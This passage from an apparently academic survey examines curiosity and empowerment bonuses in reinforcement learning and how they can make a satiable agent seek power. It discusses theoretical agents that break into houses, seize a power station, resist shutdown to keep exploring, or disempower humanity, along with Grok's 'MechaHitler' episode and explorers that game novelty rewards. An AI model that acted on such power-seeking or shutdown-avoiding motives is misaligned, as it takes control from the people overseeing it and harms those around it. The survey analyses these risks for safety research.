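$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

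The first term in the brackets is large if the agent can reach many different states. The second is small if each action has a predictable result. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on the agent's situation and abilities, not on what it actually does.

On an open grid with four moves, the agent can reach four squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so only three results are possible and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. In a sealed box that it can't affect, its empowerment is zero. A screen of static also gives it zero empowerment if its actions don't affect the picture.

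Looking one step ahead can miss control that takes longer to show. In an example from Belikov, the agent makes two choices, and a signal then comes on only if they were different. The first choice has no visible effect by itself, and the second tells an observer nothing about the signal without the first. Together they determine it completely, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. The general formula for $k$ steps replaces the single action with a sequence:

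$$\mathcal{E}_k(s) = \max I(A_1, \dots, A_k; S_k \mid s)$$

An agent usually can't calculate the maximum, so it trains a network $q$ to guess which action led from one state to the next. Its reward is

$$r = \log_2 q(a \mid s, s') - \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

On average, this bonus is never more than the true empowerment. It starts low because $q$ predicts poorly at first, and it grows as learning improves $q$.

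With a fixed number of actions, one-step empowerment is at most the logarithm of that number. With continuous actions, such as turning a perfectly precise dial, it can be infinite. In either case, the agent can collect the empowerment bonus at every step for as long as it runs.

It can do so without going anywhere. A dial with 1,024 distinguishable settings gives the agent 10 bits per turn, five times as much as walking the open grid. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. Two agents can also become each other's toy. If one can send any of eight messages and the other reliably sends a matching reply, the first has 3 bits of empowerment per exchange, even if the messages are meaningless.

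Belikov thinks changes to the agent probably can't solve this problem, and proposes giving the agent a limited energy supply. Every action uses energy, and the agent moves less accurately when its energy is low. If half its moves on the open grid come out at random, its empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45, so it has a reason to leave the toy and find food. The agenda includes a plan to test this with a controllable toy and a noisy television, but so far it is only a proposal. Even if it works, the agent could return to the toy as soon as it has eaten, because its drive for control is as strong as before.

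Belikov wants to build agents that keep developing, so a bonus that runs out is a problem, but the designer of a satiable agent would welcome it. Toys and static are bad for both goals, because the agent stops exploring but its drive for reward is never satisfied.

### The bonuses compared

In this table, a bonus runs out if the reward for another step eventually falls to zero or arbitrarily close to it. The last column gives the undiscounted total over an unlimited lifetime.

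| Bonus | Condition | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs out** | | |
| Information gain about fixed hypotheses | finite starting uncertainty, and one hypothesis is true | on average, at most the starting uncertainty |
| Learning progress on one fixed test | none | at most the starting error |
| **Runs out only in a finite world** | | |
| Visit count, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | a finite number of states | no limit, though the payments shrink |
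| Prediction error | a predictable world that the model can learn | finite if the error falls fast enough |
| Random network distillation | a finite set of observations and no forgetting | finite if the mismatch falls fast enough |
| Learning progress on new experience | a finite supply of learnable patterns, no forgetting and no reward for fitting noise | finite if the world has only so much to teach |
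| **Never runs out** | | |
| Novelty reset each episode | new episodes keep coming | no limit |
| Information gain about a changing state | the state keeps changing unpredictably | no limit |
| Policy entropy | the agent has at least two actions | no limit |
| Empowerment | the agent can still affect what it observes | no limit |

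## What an added curiosity term does to a satiable objective

Suppose an agent has to store thirty meals but explores too little, so its designer adds a curiosity bonus. Its objective is now a capped need plus a weight $w$ times its curiosity $C$:

$$U = \min\left(\frac{m}{30},\, 1\right) + wC$$

Here $m$ is the number of meals in the store and $C$ is the number of new rooms the agent has seen. A full store holds 30 meals and is worth 1, and further meals add nothing. If $w$ is 0.001, a new room is worth about 3% of a meal, so the agent mostly looks for food until the store is full.

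### Once the store is full

After that, every plan that leaves the store full scores the same on food, and only curiosity distinguishes one plan from another.

| Plan | Food term | New rooms | $U$ if $w$ = 0.001 | $U$ if $w$ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Search ten empty rooms nearby | 1 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.00001 |
| Break into every house in town | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1.001 |

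Without the bonus, the three plans tie, so the agent has no reason either to break into anyone's house or to avoid doing so. Any weight above zero breaks the tie in favour of the plan with the most new rooms. Dividing the weight by a thousand narrows the gaps between the plans' scores but doesn't change their order.

The size of the weight matters when exploring puts the food at risk. A plan with probability $p$ of emptying the store has an expected worth of $1 - p + wC$, so the agent prefers it to staying at home when $wC$ is greater than $p$. To see ten new rooms, it will accept up to a 1% chance of losing its food with a weight of 0.001, but only 0.001% with a weight of 0.000001. A more capable agent can lower $p$ by putting a better lock on the store, and then even a tiny weight is enough to make it explore. If the number of rooms is unlimited, the agent may also give up its food altogether.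 At the smaller weight, it would trade the full store for more than a million new rooms.

The bonus also gives the agent a reason to stay switched on. Suppose its operators plan to turn it off tonight, when the store is full and safe. If the agent cares only about filling the store, it loses nothing. But if it also has the bonus and could have seen ten new rooms a day for another year, it loses 3,650 rooms, which at a weight of 0.001 are worth more than three full stores.

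A bonus with a finite lifetime total limits how much the agent will risk. If it can expect at most three bits of information gain, and each bit is worth 0.01, it won't accept more than a 3% chance of losing its food to satisfy its curiosity. Until it has those three bits, it still prefers whichever safe plan gives it more of them.

### One insatiable preference is enough

The diver with an open-ended wish to improve the world has the same problem. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that can meet nearly all of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. If more resources would always serve its one remaining goal better, the AI still prefers to use the rest of the universe for that goal.

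The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be satisfied. For example, if each goal independently has a 5% chance of being insatiable, an AI with twenty goals has a 64% chance of having at least one insatiable goal, and an AI with fifty has a 92% chance. A designer who adds a curiosity bonus that never runs out guarantees that the AI has at least one.

The argument doesn't require the AI to dislike people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered even though many humans care about them, because humans also want land and wood. Leaving people alone would use some of an AI's resources, though perhaps very little, so the AI would need a reason to do it.

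In the formula, such a reason would be a third term, for example a loss of 5 for breaking into houses. At a weight of 0.001, the thousand rooms in town are worth 1, so the agent stays out. The argument from one insatiable preference therefore shows that the agent always has a use for more resources. Whether it takes them from people depends on what else it values and how much it could learn.

### An agent that has to try everything

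Instead of adding a curiosity bonus, some researchers design agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as any agent could from their position, whatever world they are in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this guarantee leads to disaster in a dangerous world.

Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ is the average of its expected future rewards, usually with discounting, so a value of 1 means full reward forever. $V^*$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

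$$V^* - V^\pi \to 0$$

as time goes on, with probability 1. This is a modest standard in one respect. An agent that has fallen into a pit it can't leave meets it perfectly, because nothing else could do better from the bottom of the pit.

The guarantee also requires the agent to keep testing actions that have never worked. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button nine times and nothing has happened. There is a possible world identical to the real one except that the tenth press brings full reward forever. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart without pressing the button again. If it never does, then in the other world it keeps missing out on full reward, and its shortfall never goes to zero. To keep the guarantee, it has to press a tenth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later press.

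The argument about buttons also applies to any sequence of actions that a program could specify, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. The agent has to carry out every such sequence infinitely often, which is why Cohen and colleagues call the result the "Try Everything" lemma.

Suppose one of those sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's chance of surviving a hundred attempts is then at most about 37%. For five hundred it is less than 1%, and for a thousand it is at most about 0.004%. If the attempts never end, its chance of survival goes to zero. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunity stops coming up. The theorem therefore states that every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer keeps getting recognisable chances to bring it about.

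Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient can use even a pen for self-harm. An agent that acts freely in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself, so an agent with no way to do so has lost most of its abilities. They prove a similar result for agents whose shortfall goes to zero only on average over time.

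The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster comes, which could be long after people stop using the agent. But it shows that a common way of proving that exploration works is unsafe to rely on. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, in which case trying everything does no lasting harm.

### Heaven, and an agent that could stop

The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still get full reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't get almost full reward nearly all the time.

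Without this assumption, the agent need not press the red button. If its value is already approaching 1, a world where the tenth press brings full reward forever offers almost no improvement, so the agent's shortfall goes to zero even if it never presses. Cohen and colleagues say that designers could give an agent near-maximal reward forever and build it to recognise this. It could then stop exploring, and its policy would in effect freeze. The agents that researchers have so far designed with the guarantee would keep trying everything even then.

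A satiable agent that gets a reward of 1 for each day it has enough to eat is in heaven by this definition if it can be sure of having enough to eat on all future days.

Even a small curiosity bonus can make a satiable agent start exploring again. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.99 a day for having enough to eat and up to 0.01 for novelty. Once it has seen everything nearby, its reward stays at 0.99, but pressing the red button might still bring 1 a day forever. If its designers have guaranteed that it will become optimal for the combined reward in every computable world, it has to go back to pressing the button.

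Designers can build a curious agent without that guarantee. AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, lacks it and may stop exploring when it judges the risk no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The safe action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that the date never comes.

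With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. If the date was step 150, the agent will never find out and lose half the available reward forever.

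This drawback comes with being able to stop. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether someone who jumped from high enough would start to fly, and being bothered that there was no safe way to find out.

### From curiosity to control

A curious agent can also endanger people without endangering itself. In this argument, power is useful to the agent because it helps the agent learn. Learning takes instruments, energy and time, so an agent that always wants to learn more can always use more of them.

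Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideal agent seeks power because it wants to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open, even when power brings no extra reward. They warn that even an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity would seek power.

Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. They start from variational empowerment, which is an agent's working estimate of its empowerment, and rewrite it as

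$$\text{estimate} = \text{empowerment} - \text{average of } \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\Vert\, \zeta_i)$$

The sum runs over the next few steps. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the best policy, $\pi^*$, with the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, $\zeta$. As the agent learns, the two converge and the sum goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises its empowerment.

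The mathematics shows that the estimate rises to the true empowerment, not that the empowerment itself grows. Take an agent in the corner of a grid, where its true empowerment is about 1.58 bits. If the sum is 0.5 bits at first, the estimate is 1.08 bits. Learning can raise the estimate to 1.58 bits while the agent stays in the corner and gains no further control.

Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. If both regions bring the same immediate reward, an agent that values empowerment picks the first. This is correct, and the same tie-breaking occurs in the table of plans above, but it happens because the objective includes control. An agent that seeks only information might choose differently, since it learns nothing from a dial it already understands, even if the dial gives it plenty of control.

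The paper reports no experiments, and it assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and gives the true world some probability from the start. It is convincing as a warning about rewarding empowerment, but less so as evidence that curiosity in general turns into a desire for control.

### Needs that call for ever more control

An agent might also seek control without any curiosity bonus. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) considers agents with bodies that wear out. Such an agent drifts towards states it can't recover from, as an animal drifts towards starvation, and must keep acting to avoid them.

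A dead agent can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. From this, Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that an agent with more empowerment is generally further from death, because it has more ways to avoid threats. An agent that wants to stay alive for as long as possible in an unpredictable world should therefore try to increase its control over the future, in both the short and long term. Its wish to keep meeting its needs is insatiable, even though each need may be as satiable as hunger.

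How much an agent gains from taking control of resources depends heavily on how long it needs to survive. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of surviving each year and could raise this to 99.9% by taking control of the local power station. Over one year, the power station adds less than one percentage point to its chance of survival, so an agent that needs to last only a few days has little reason to take it. Over a century, it raises the chance from 37% to 90%.

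The argument from survival to maximum empowerment is not a proof. A dead agent has zero empowerment, but it doesn't follow that every increase in empowerment makes death less likely. Being able to turn a dial, for example, gives an agent more control but no food. An agent might also survive best by doing one reliable thing, such as staying near a well, instead of keeping many options open.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. They argue that a vulnerable agent would have learned to avoid actions it can't undo, and would gain from protecting others whose help preserves its future options. This argument depends on the agent continuing to need others. Seizing the power station could preserve all of the agent's options while removing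 many of everyone else's.

Some of the evidence they cite is less favourable to their view than they suggest. In one experiment, pairs of agents had to keep their internal variables in balance to survive. Agents helped a partner only when the partner's distance from its set points counted towards their own drive, not when they could merely observe its condition. Shared vulnerability was not enough in that case, and the designers had to build concern for others into the objective.

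Another cited example is agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states. These agents wander when they have plenty of energy and go straight to food when they run low. The combined formula predicts this behaviour, in which hunger interrupts exploration but nothing ends it permanently.

### Whether power-seeking follows by default

Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can predict from these arguments. Their debate is about instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as money or staying alive, are useful for almost any goal.

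In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals achieve them. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many personal goals, but would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad.

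A curious agent could therefore find a power station very useful for learning and still not seize it. Anyone who predicts that it would has to show that the agent cares too little about the people who depend on the station. Thorstad thinks that the usual examples of badly trained agents don't show this, because most involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests that the keys opened. Language models understand what people want much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

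One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do after long training on a reward. An uncapped curiosity term is a hard case for Thorstad's objection. Thorstad allows that disaster could follow if an agent valued some achievable amount of its goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Suppose an agent values a full store at 1 and counts that harm as a loss of 10. If each new room adds 0.001, more than 10,000 rooms would outweigh the harm. A larger penalty raises that threshold, but enough rooms would still outweigh it unless too few are within reach or the agent treats the harm as forbidden regardless of the reward.

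Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney considers an agent with random goals, as likely to favour one outcome as another, and defines power as having a wider range of results to choose from.

Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and a second door leads to a choice between A, B and C. If the agent's goals are random, C is its favourite a third of the time, and it then has to take the second door. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it picks one at random, so overall it takes the second door two thirds of the time. If a door provides something that helps with any goal, such as money, an agent with any goals at all will choose it, and will even accept some small risk to reach it.

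Tarsney shows that gathering information counts as gaining power in this sense. If an agent gives nothing up to learn something, it can still do whatever it would have done without that knowledge, so its range of choices never shrinks. Agents may therefore look for information by default, whatever their goals.

Suppose one door leads to outcome A and a second door leads to a choice between B and C. If all three outcomes leave a satiable agent with enough to eat, and it has no other goals, it is indifferent among them and takes each door half the time. A curiosity bonus of any size breaks the tie in favor of the most interesting outcome. If A, B and C are equally likely to be the most interesting, the agent now takes the second door two thirds of the time.

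Tarsney's results are less useful for predicting particular choices. Most real decisions open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives strictly more power. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and also make the more powerful option better for most goals. The results are more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would include almost every possibility it could have had otherwise.

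### Keeping humanity because it is interesting

Elon Musk has argued that an AI that never stops being curious would favour humanity. His company xAI, which makes the Grok models and has the mission of understanding the universe, launched in 2023 with a plan to make an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his reasoning that humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

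Musk set out the argument at greater length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and survive. It would also want to see what becomes of humanity. Getting rid of people would free up material for only a tiny number of extra robots, much the same as the existing ones, and the AI would lose what it could have learned from watching people. Musk doesn't expect humans to control an intelligence far greater than their own, and he called the outcome he described probable at best.

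This argument is stronger than the comparison with rocks makes it seem. If an AI already has a million times the resources of Earth, taking Earth would increase them by only a millionth. People would be worth more than that even if they were only slightly informative.

Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, and they haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them. Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms, since it could build a million varieties of robot. And some scientists sought the truth about physics while serving the Nazi or Soviet governments, so a love of truth in one field doesn't guarantee good values.

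Astral Codex Ten responds to the original plan by noting that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also scan everyone once and then study simulations that need few resources. This weakens Musk's point about lost information, because an AI with a good enough record of humans would lose little by getting rid of them.

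People also might not stay interesting to the AI. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happens in them, and then returned to less pleasant experiments. If the AI's curiosity fades as it learns, as information gain about a fixed subject does, its reason to keep people fades too. If its curiosity never fades, it may prefer something even harder to predict, such as random noise. Musk's plan works only if humans keep satisfying the AI's curiosity better than anything else does.

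Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could build an AI that cares about truth. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the same online supplement as their argument about satiable preferences, they argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it value truth. As an example of instructions misfiring, they cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. They add that an AI that did value truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

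Musk has kept to the main idea. In October 2026, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principle for a safe AI is to seek the truth and be curious about everything in the universe. According to a Chinese translation of the interview, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), such an AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. It would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. Musk thereby concedes much of what Patel said about chimpanzees and lets the AI set the boundaries of the reserve.

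In an interview released on 1 December and translated in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk suggested that an AI could instead aim to maximise the overall freedom of action of all humanity. This goal is closer to empowerment than to curiosity, except that it concerns people's control over their future rather than the machine's. It would be just as open-ended, but keeping people in a laboratory would work against it, however much the AI learned from them.

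## Ways to bound curiosity

Designers who add a curiosity bonus usually want an agent that explores while it is learning and then focuses on its task. They can eventually remove the bonus, make it cancel out, give it to a different agent or limit what it can outweigh. Most of these methods come from researchers who wanted higher scores, so their guarantees concern task reward. Such guarantees are not enough for satiable agents, because once the store is full, many plans earn the full task reward and the guarantees don't determine which one the agent picks.

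### Fading the bonus to zero

The simplest method multiplies the bonus by a factor $\zeta$ that shrinks during training:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \zeta_n\, r_{\text{curiosity}}, \qquad \zeta_n = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{n}{C}\right)$$

Here $n$ counts rounds of training. If $C$ is 15,000, the bonus has half its original weight after 7,500 rounds and none after 15,000. From then on, the best policy for the agent's reward is the best policy for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a bonus that persists can keep an agent exploring places it already understands and leave it with a worse final policy.

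The agent also has to learn to manage without the bonus. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested fading on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents without curiosity hardly ever score. They reduced a random network distillation bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The HyperX agents in the treasure rooms stopped exploring in much the same way.

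A fixed schedule also requires the designer to know when exploring should end. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that a fading bonus beat a constant one across 61 Atari games. But in one game, Carnival, their adaptive method gave curiosity more weight towards the end of training, when a fading bonus would have been small, and the score jumped.

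Fading the curiosity weight to exactly zero removes the tie-breaking problem from the reward, though the agent may still prefer novelty.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, looked for rewards that a designer can add without changing which policy is best. They gave each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and paid the agent for the change in potential when it moves to a new state $s'$:

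$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a potential of 2. It can visit a library with a potential of 5 and a cellar with a potential of 10. Leaving through the exit, which has a potential of 0, ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Route | Added reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, exit | −2 | −2 |
| Hall, library, hall, exit | 2.5, −3.2, −2 | −2 |
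| Hall, library, cellar, exit | 2.5, 4, −10 | −2 |

Every route adds the same amount, so only the task reward can make one better than another. The agent earns 2.5 for entering the library, but it gives this back later. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and over $N$ steps only the ends remain:

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change where it started, and designers set the final potential to zero so that it can't gain by choosing where it ends. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

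Keramati and Gutkin reward an agent for reducing its drive. This is nearly potential-based shaping, with the negative of the drive as the potential, but the rewards don't cancel completely over time because discounting leaves a penalty for staying hungry.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with these added rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials as its first estimates of value. A designer who gives the cellar a high potential is therefore giving the agent a first guess that the cellar is worth visiting, which experience can correct, rather than a desire to be there.

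A curiosity bonus doesn't fit the 1999 formula, because it depends on everything the agent has seen and not just on where it is. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way around this. They pay the bonus $F_n$ as usual at every step except the last, where the agent pays it all back:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

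With a discount factor of 0.9, bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps of a three-step episode have a discounted value of 1.45 at the start. On the last step, the agent receives a penalty of about 1.79, which also discounts to 1.45 and so cancels the bonuses.

Because the bonuses are always deducted at the end, an agent may wrongly learn that the places it reaches late are bad. The researchers reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction averages zero. They tested this method in DoorKey, a grid where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table shows how many training steps the agents took to reach the goal reliably and, in brackets, the average length of their route afterwards.

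| Size of bonus | Bonus with repayment | Plain bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.46 million (37.3) | 2.95 million (35.9) |
| Medium | 1.67 million (51.8) | 2.88 million (60.5) | never |
| Large | 1.26 million (51.2) | 6.07 million (62.0) | never |

The agents with the small bonus also had a lower discount factor, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The repayment helped most where the plain bonus most often changed the best policy. In a second task, walking along a cliff, agents with a plain bonus got distracted and never reached the goal, while agents with the repayment did as well as agents with no bonus.

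The proof does not cover empowerment, because that bonus depends on the agent's future actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to a family of conversions.

Long episodes are a worse problem. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 received a thousand steps before the end requires a final penalty of about 23,000 to cancel it. When Forbes and colleagues tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge in 2025, the agents never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus one step later avoided such large penalties, but those agents still did worse than agents with a plain bonus.

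Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) found in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that potential-based shaping did no better than task reward alone on 29 simulated robot tasks. They conclude that the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged rarely holds in practice. But the guarantee covers only which policy is optimal, and training can fail to find that policy with or without shaping.

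The method also relies on agents being slow to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run, which the 2024 paper counts as an advantage. The researchers suspect that agents given the small bonus in DoorKey discovered this too early and stopped exploring. A very capable planner would see it at once. The bonus would then be harmless, because all the plans that keep the store full would tie again, but it would also give the agent no reason to explore.

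The 2025 method, called ADOPS, keeps the curiosity bonus and corrects it only where it would change which action the agent prefers. Suppose action A is worth 10 for the task and B is worth 9, but B also has a curiosity bonus of 3. B's total would be 12 against A's 10, so ADOPS cuts B's bonus to just under 1. It would leave a bonus of 0.5 unchanged. When two actions are equally good for the task, the ideal version raises the smaller bonus until the totals are equal, so an agent with a full store would get as much reward for staying at home as for breaking into houses.

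On Montezuma's Revenge, a version that phased in the correction did better than the plain bonus. But the correction depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. If the agent wrongly rates B at 10 for the task, B keeps its whole bonus.

### Curiosity only while the task doesn't suffer

A designer can also write the priority of the task into the objective as a constraint. Let $J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{cur}}$ be the expected totals of task reward and curiosity bonus for a policy $\pi$. The agent then has to solve

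$$\max_\pi\ J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + J_{\text{cur}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

Nobody knows the maximum on the right in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second policy on task reward alone and use it as the reference. When the curious policy earns less task reward than the reference, their algorithm, EIPO, increases the weight on task reward, $1 + \alpha$.

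Suppose one policy gets a reward of 8 from the task and 5 from curiosity, and another gets 10 and 1. The first has the higher total when $\alpha = 0$ (13 to 11), but the second does when $\alpha = 1.5$ (26 to 25).

In a small test world, the goal was at the top of the map and novel objects appeared at random places along a corridor at the bottom. Agents with an ordinary curiosity bonus wandered along the corridor and did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its weight on the task fell at first, which encouraged exploration, and rose after the agent found the goal. Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on task reward alone, compared with 49% for an ordinary bonus. EIPO's gains were less consistent when the bonus was based on prediction error.

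Lee and colleagues changed the reference policy to one trained only on the extra reward, and their policy has to do at least as well at the task as that reference. This suits robot tasks, where experts write extra rewards that already point towards the goal, and their method beat those expert rewards 62% of the time. With a pure curiosity bonus, the reference policy may ignore the task altogether, which makes the constraint easy to meet. Lee and colleagues also report good results with exploration bonuses, but they have no proof that their method converges to the best policy.

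A constraint can also limit curiosity by setting a minimum amount of exploration rather than a maximum. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual weighted bonus as a relaxed form of a problem in which total exploration must reach a desired level. Such a quota is satiable because an agent that must see ten new rooms has met it after the tenth, whereas a bonus with a fixed weight also rewards the eleventh.

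EIPO sets no quota on curiosity, so even when the store is full and safe, curiosity still decides between plans that serve the task equally well. The constraint only prevents curiosity from compromising the task, so the agent could still choose a plan that harms the neighbours.

### A separate explorer

People can rely on one policy and leave exploration to another. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), an explorer learns from task reward plus an exploration bonus. A second policy, the actor, learns from the explorer's stored experience using task reward alone. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains its explorer only on the bonus and uses only the actor at test time, so the actor can perform well before exploration is complete.

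The actor's reward contains no curiosity term that could break ties, but the actor has to learn from choices it would not have made. If the explorer keeps passing the larder to look behind the next door, the actor sees little of what happens to an agent that stays and eats. Chen and colleagues adapted a decoupled design that also kept the two policies similar. On the games where curiosity helps most, it averaged only about 1.5 times the score of an agent with no curiosity, while an agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus did far better.

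The explorer's curiosity can be made finite. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, consider a robot chef that must cook in unfamiliar kitchens. Training exploration and cooking on one reward could set the trap that Norman and Clune described, since finding ingredients gains the robot nothing until it can cook. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues give each training kitchen a label. The actor learns to cook from the label, keeping only the information that cooking requires, such as where the ingredients are. The explorer is then rewarded for finding that information in the kitchen itself. It gets no reward for learning the colour of the walls, and its reward ends once it has found everything the actor needs to know. The method achieved 90% higher returns than earlier ones.

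Two papers from 2026 separate exploration from task learning in different ways. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) make several copies of a base policy and briefly train each on its own curiosity reward. They then adjust the base policy so that its copies will do better at the task. The method can find the best policy only if a few curiosity updates can reach it from some base policy. The researchers choose the final policy from among the copies by task reward, so its last updates still came from curiosity. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty and trains no policy on curiosity.

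*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Several explorer models get a bonus for novel solutions. When the bonus covered every attempt, a model could raise its reward by producing novel garbage. The method therefore filters attempts for correctness and quality, and keeps the shortest good solution to each problem. A student model learns from these solutions and then trains on correctness alone. The student may still pick up habits from the explorers, but choosing short solutions should remove much of the explorers' wandering.

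Separating the explorer from the actor moves the open-ended curiosity bonus without removing it. The explorer still has the bonus while it gathers data, which matters if it does so among people. The actor explores only as far as its task reward has taught it to, so it may fail to adapt when a resource it relies on suddenly disappears.

### Needs first, curiosity after

A strict priority ordering ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) defines this ordering for slot-machine arms that each give several kinds of reward. One arm ranks above another if it gives more of the highest-priority reward on which they differ. If food comes first and curiosity second, an agent following this ordering will choose slightly more food over any number of new rooms to explore.

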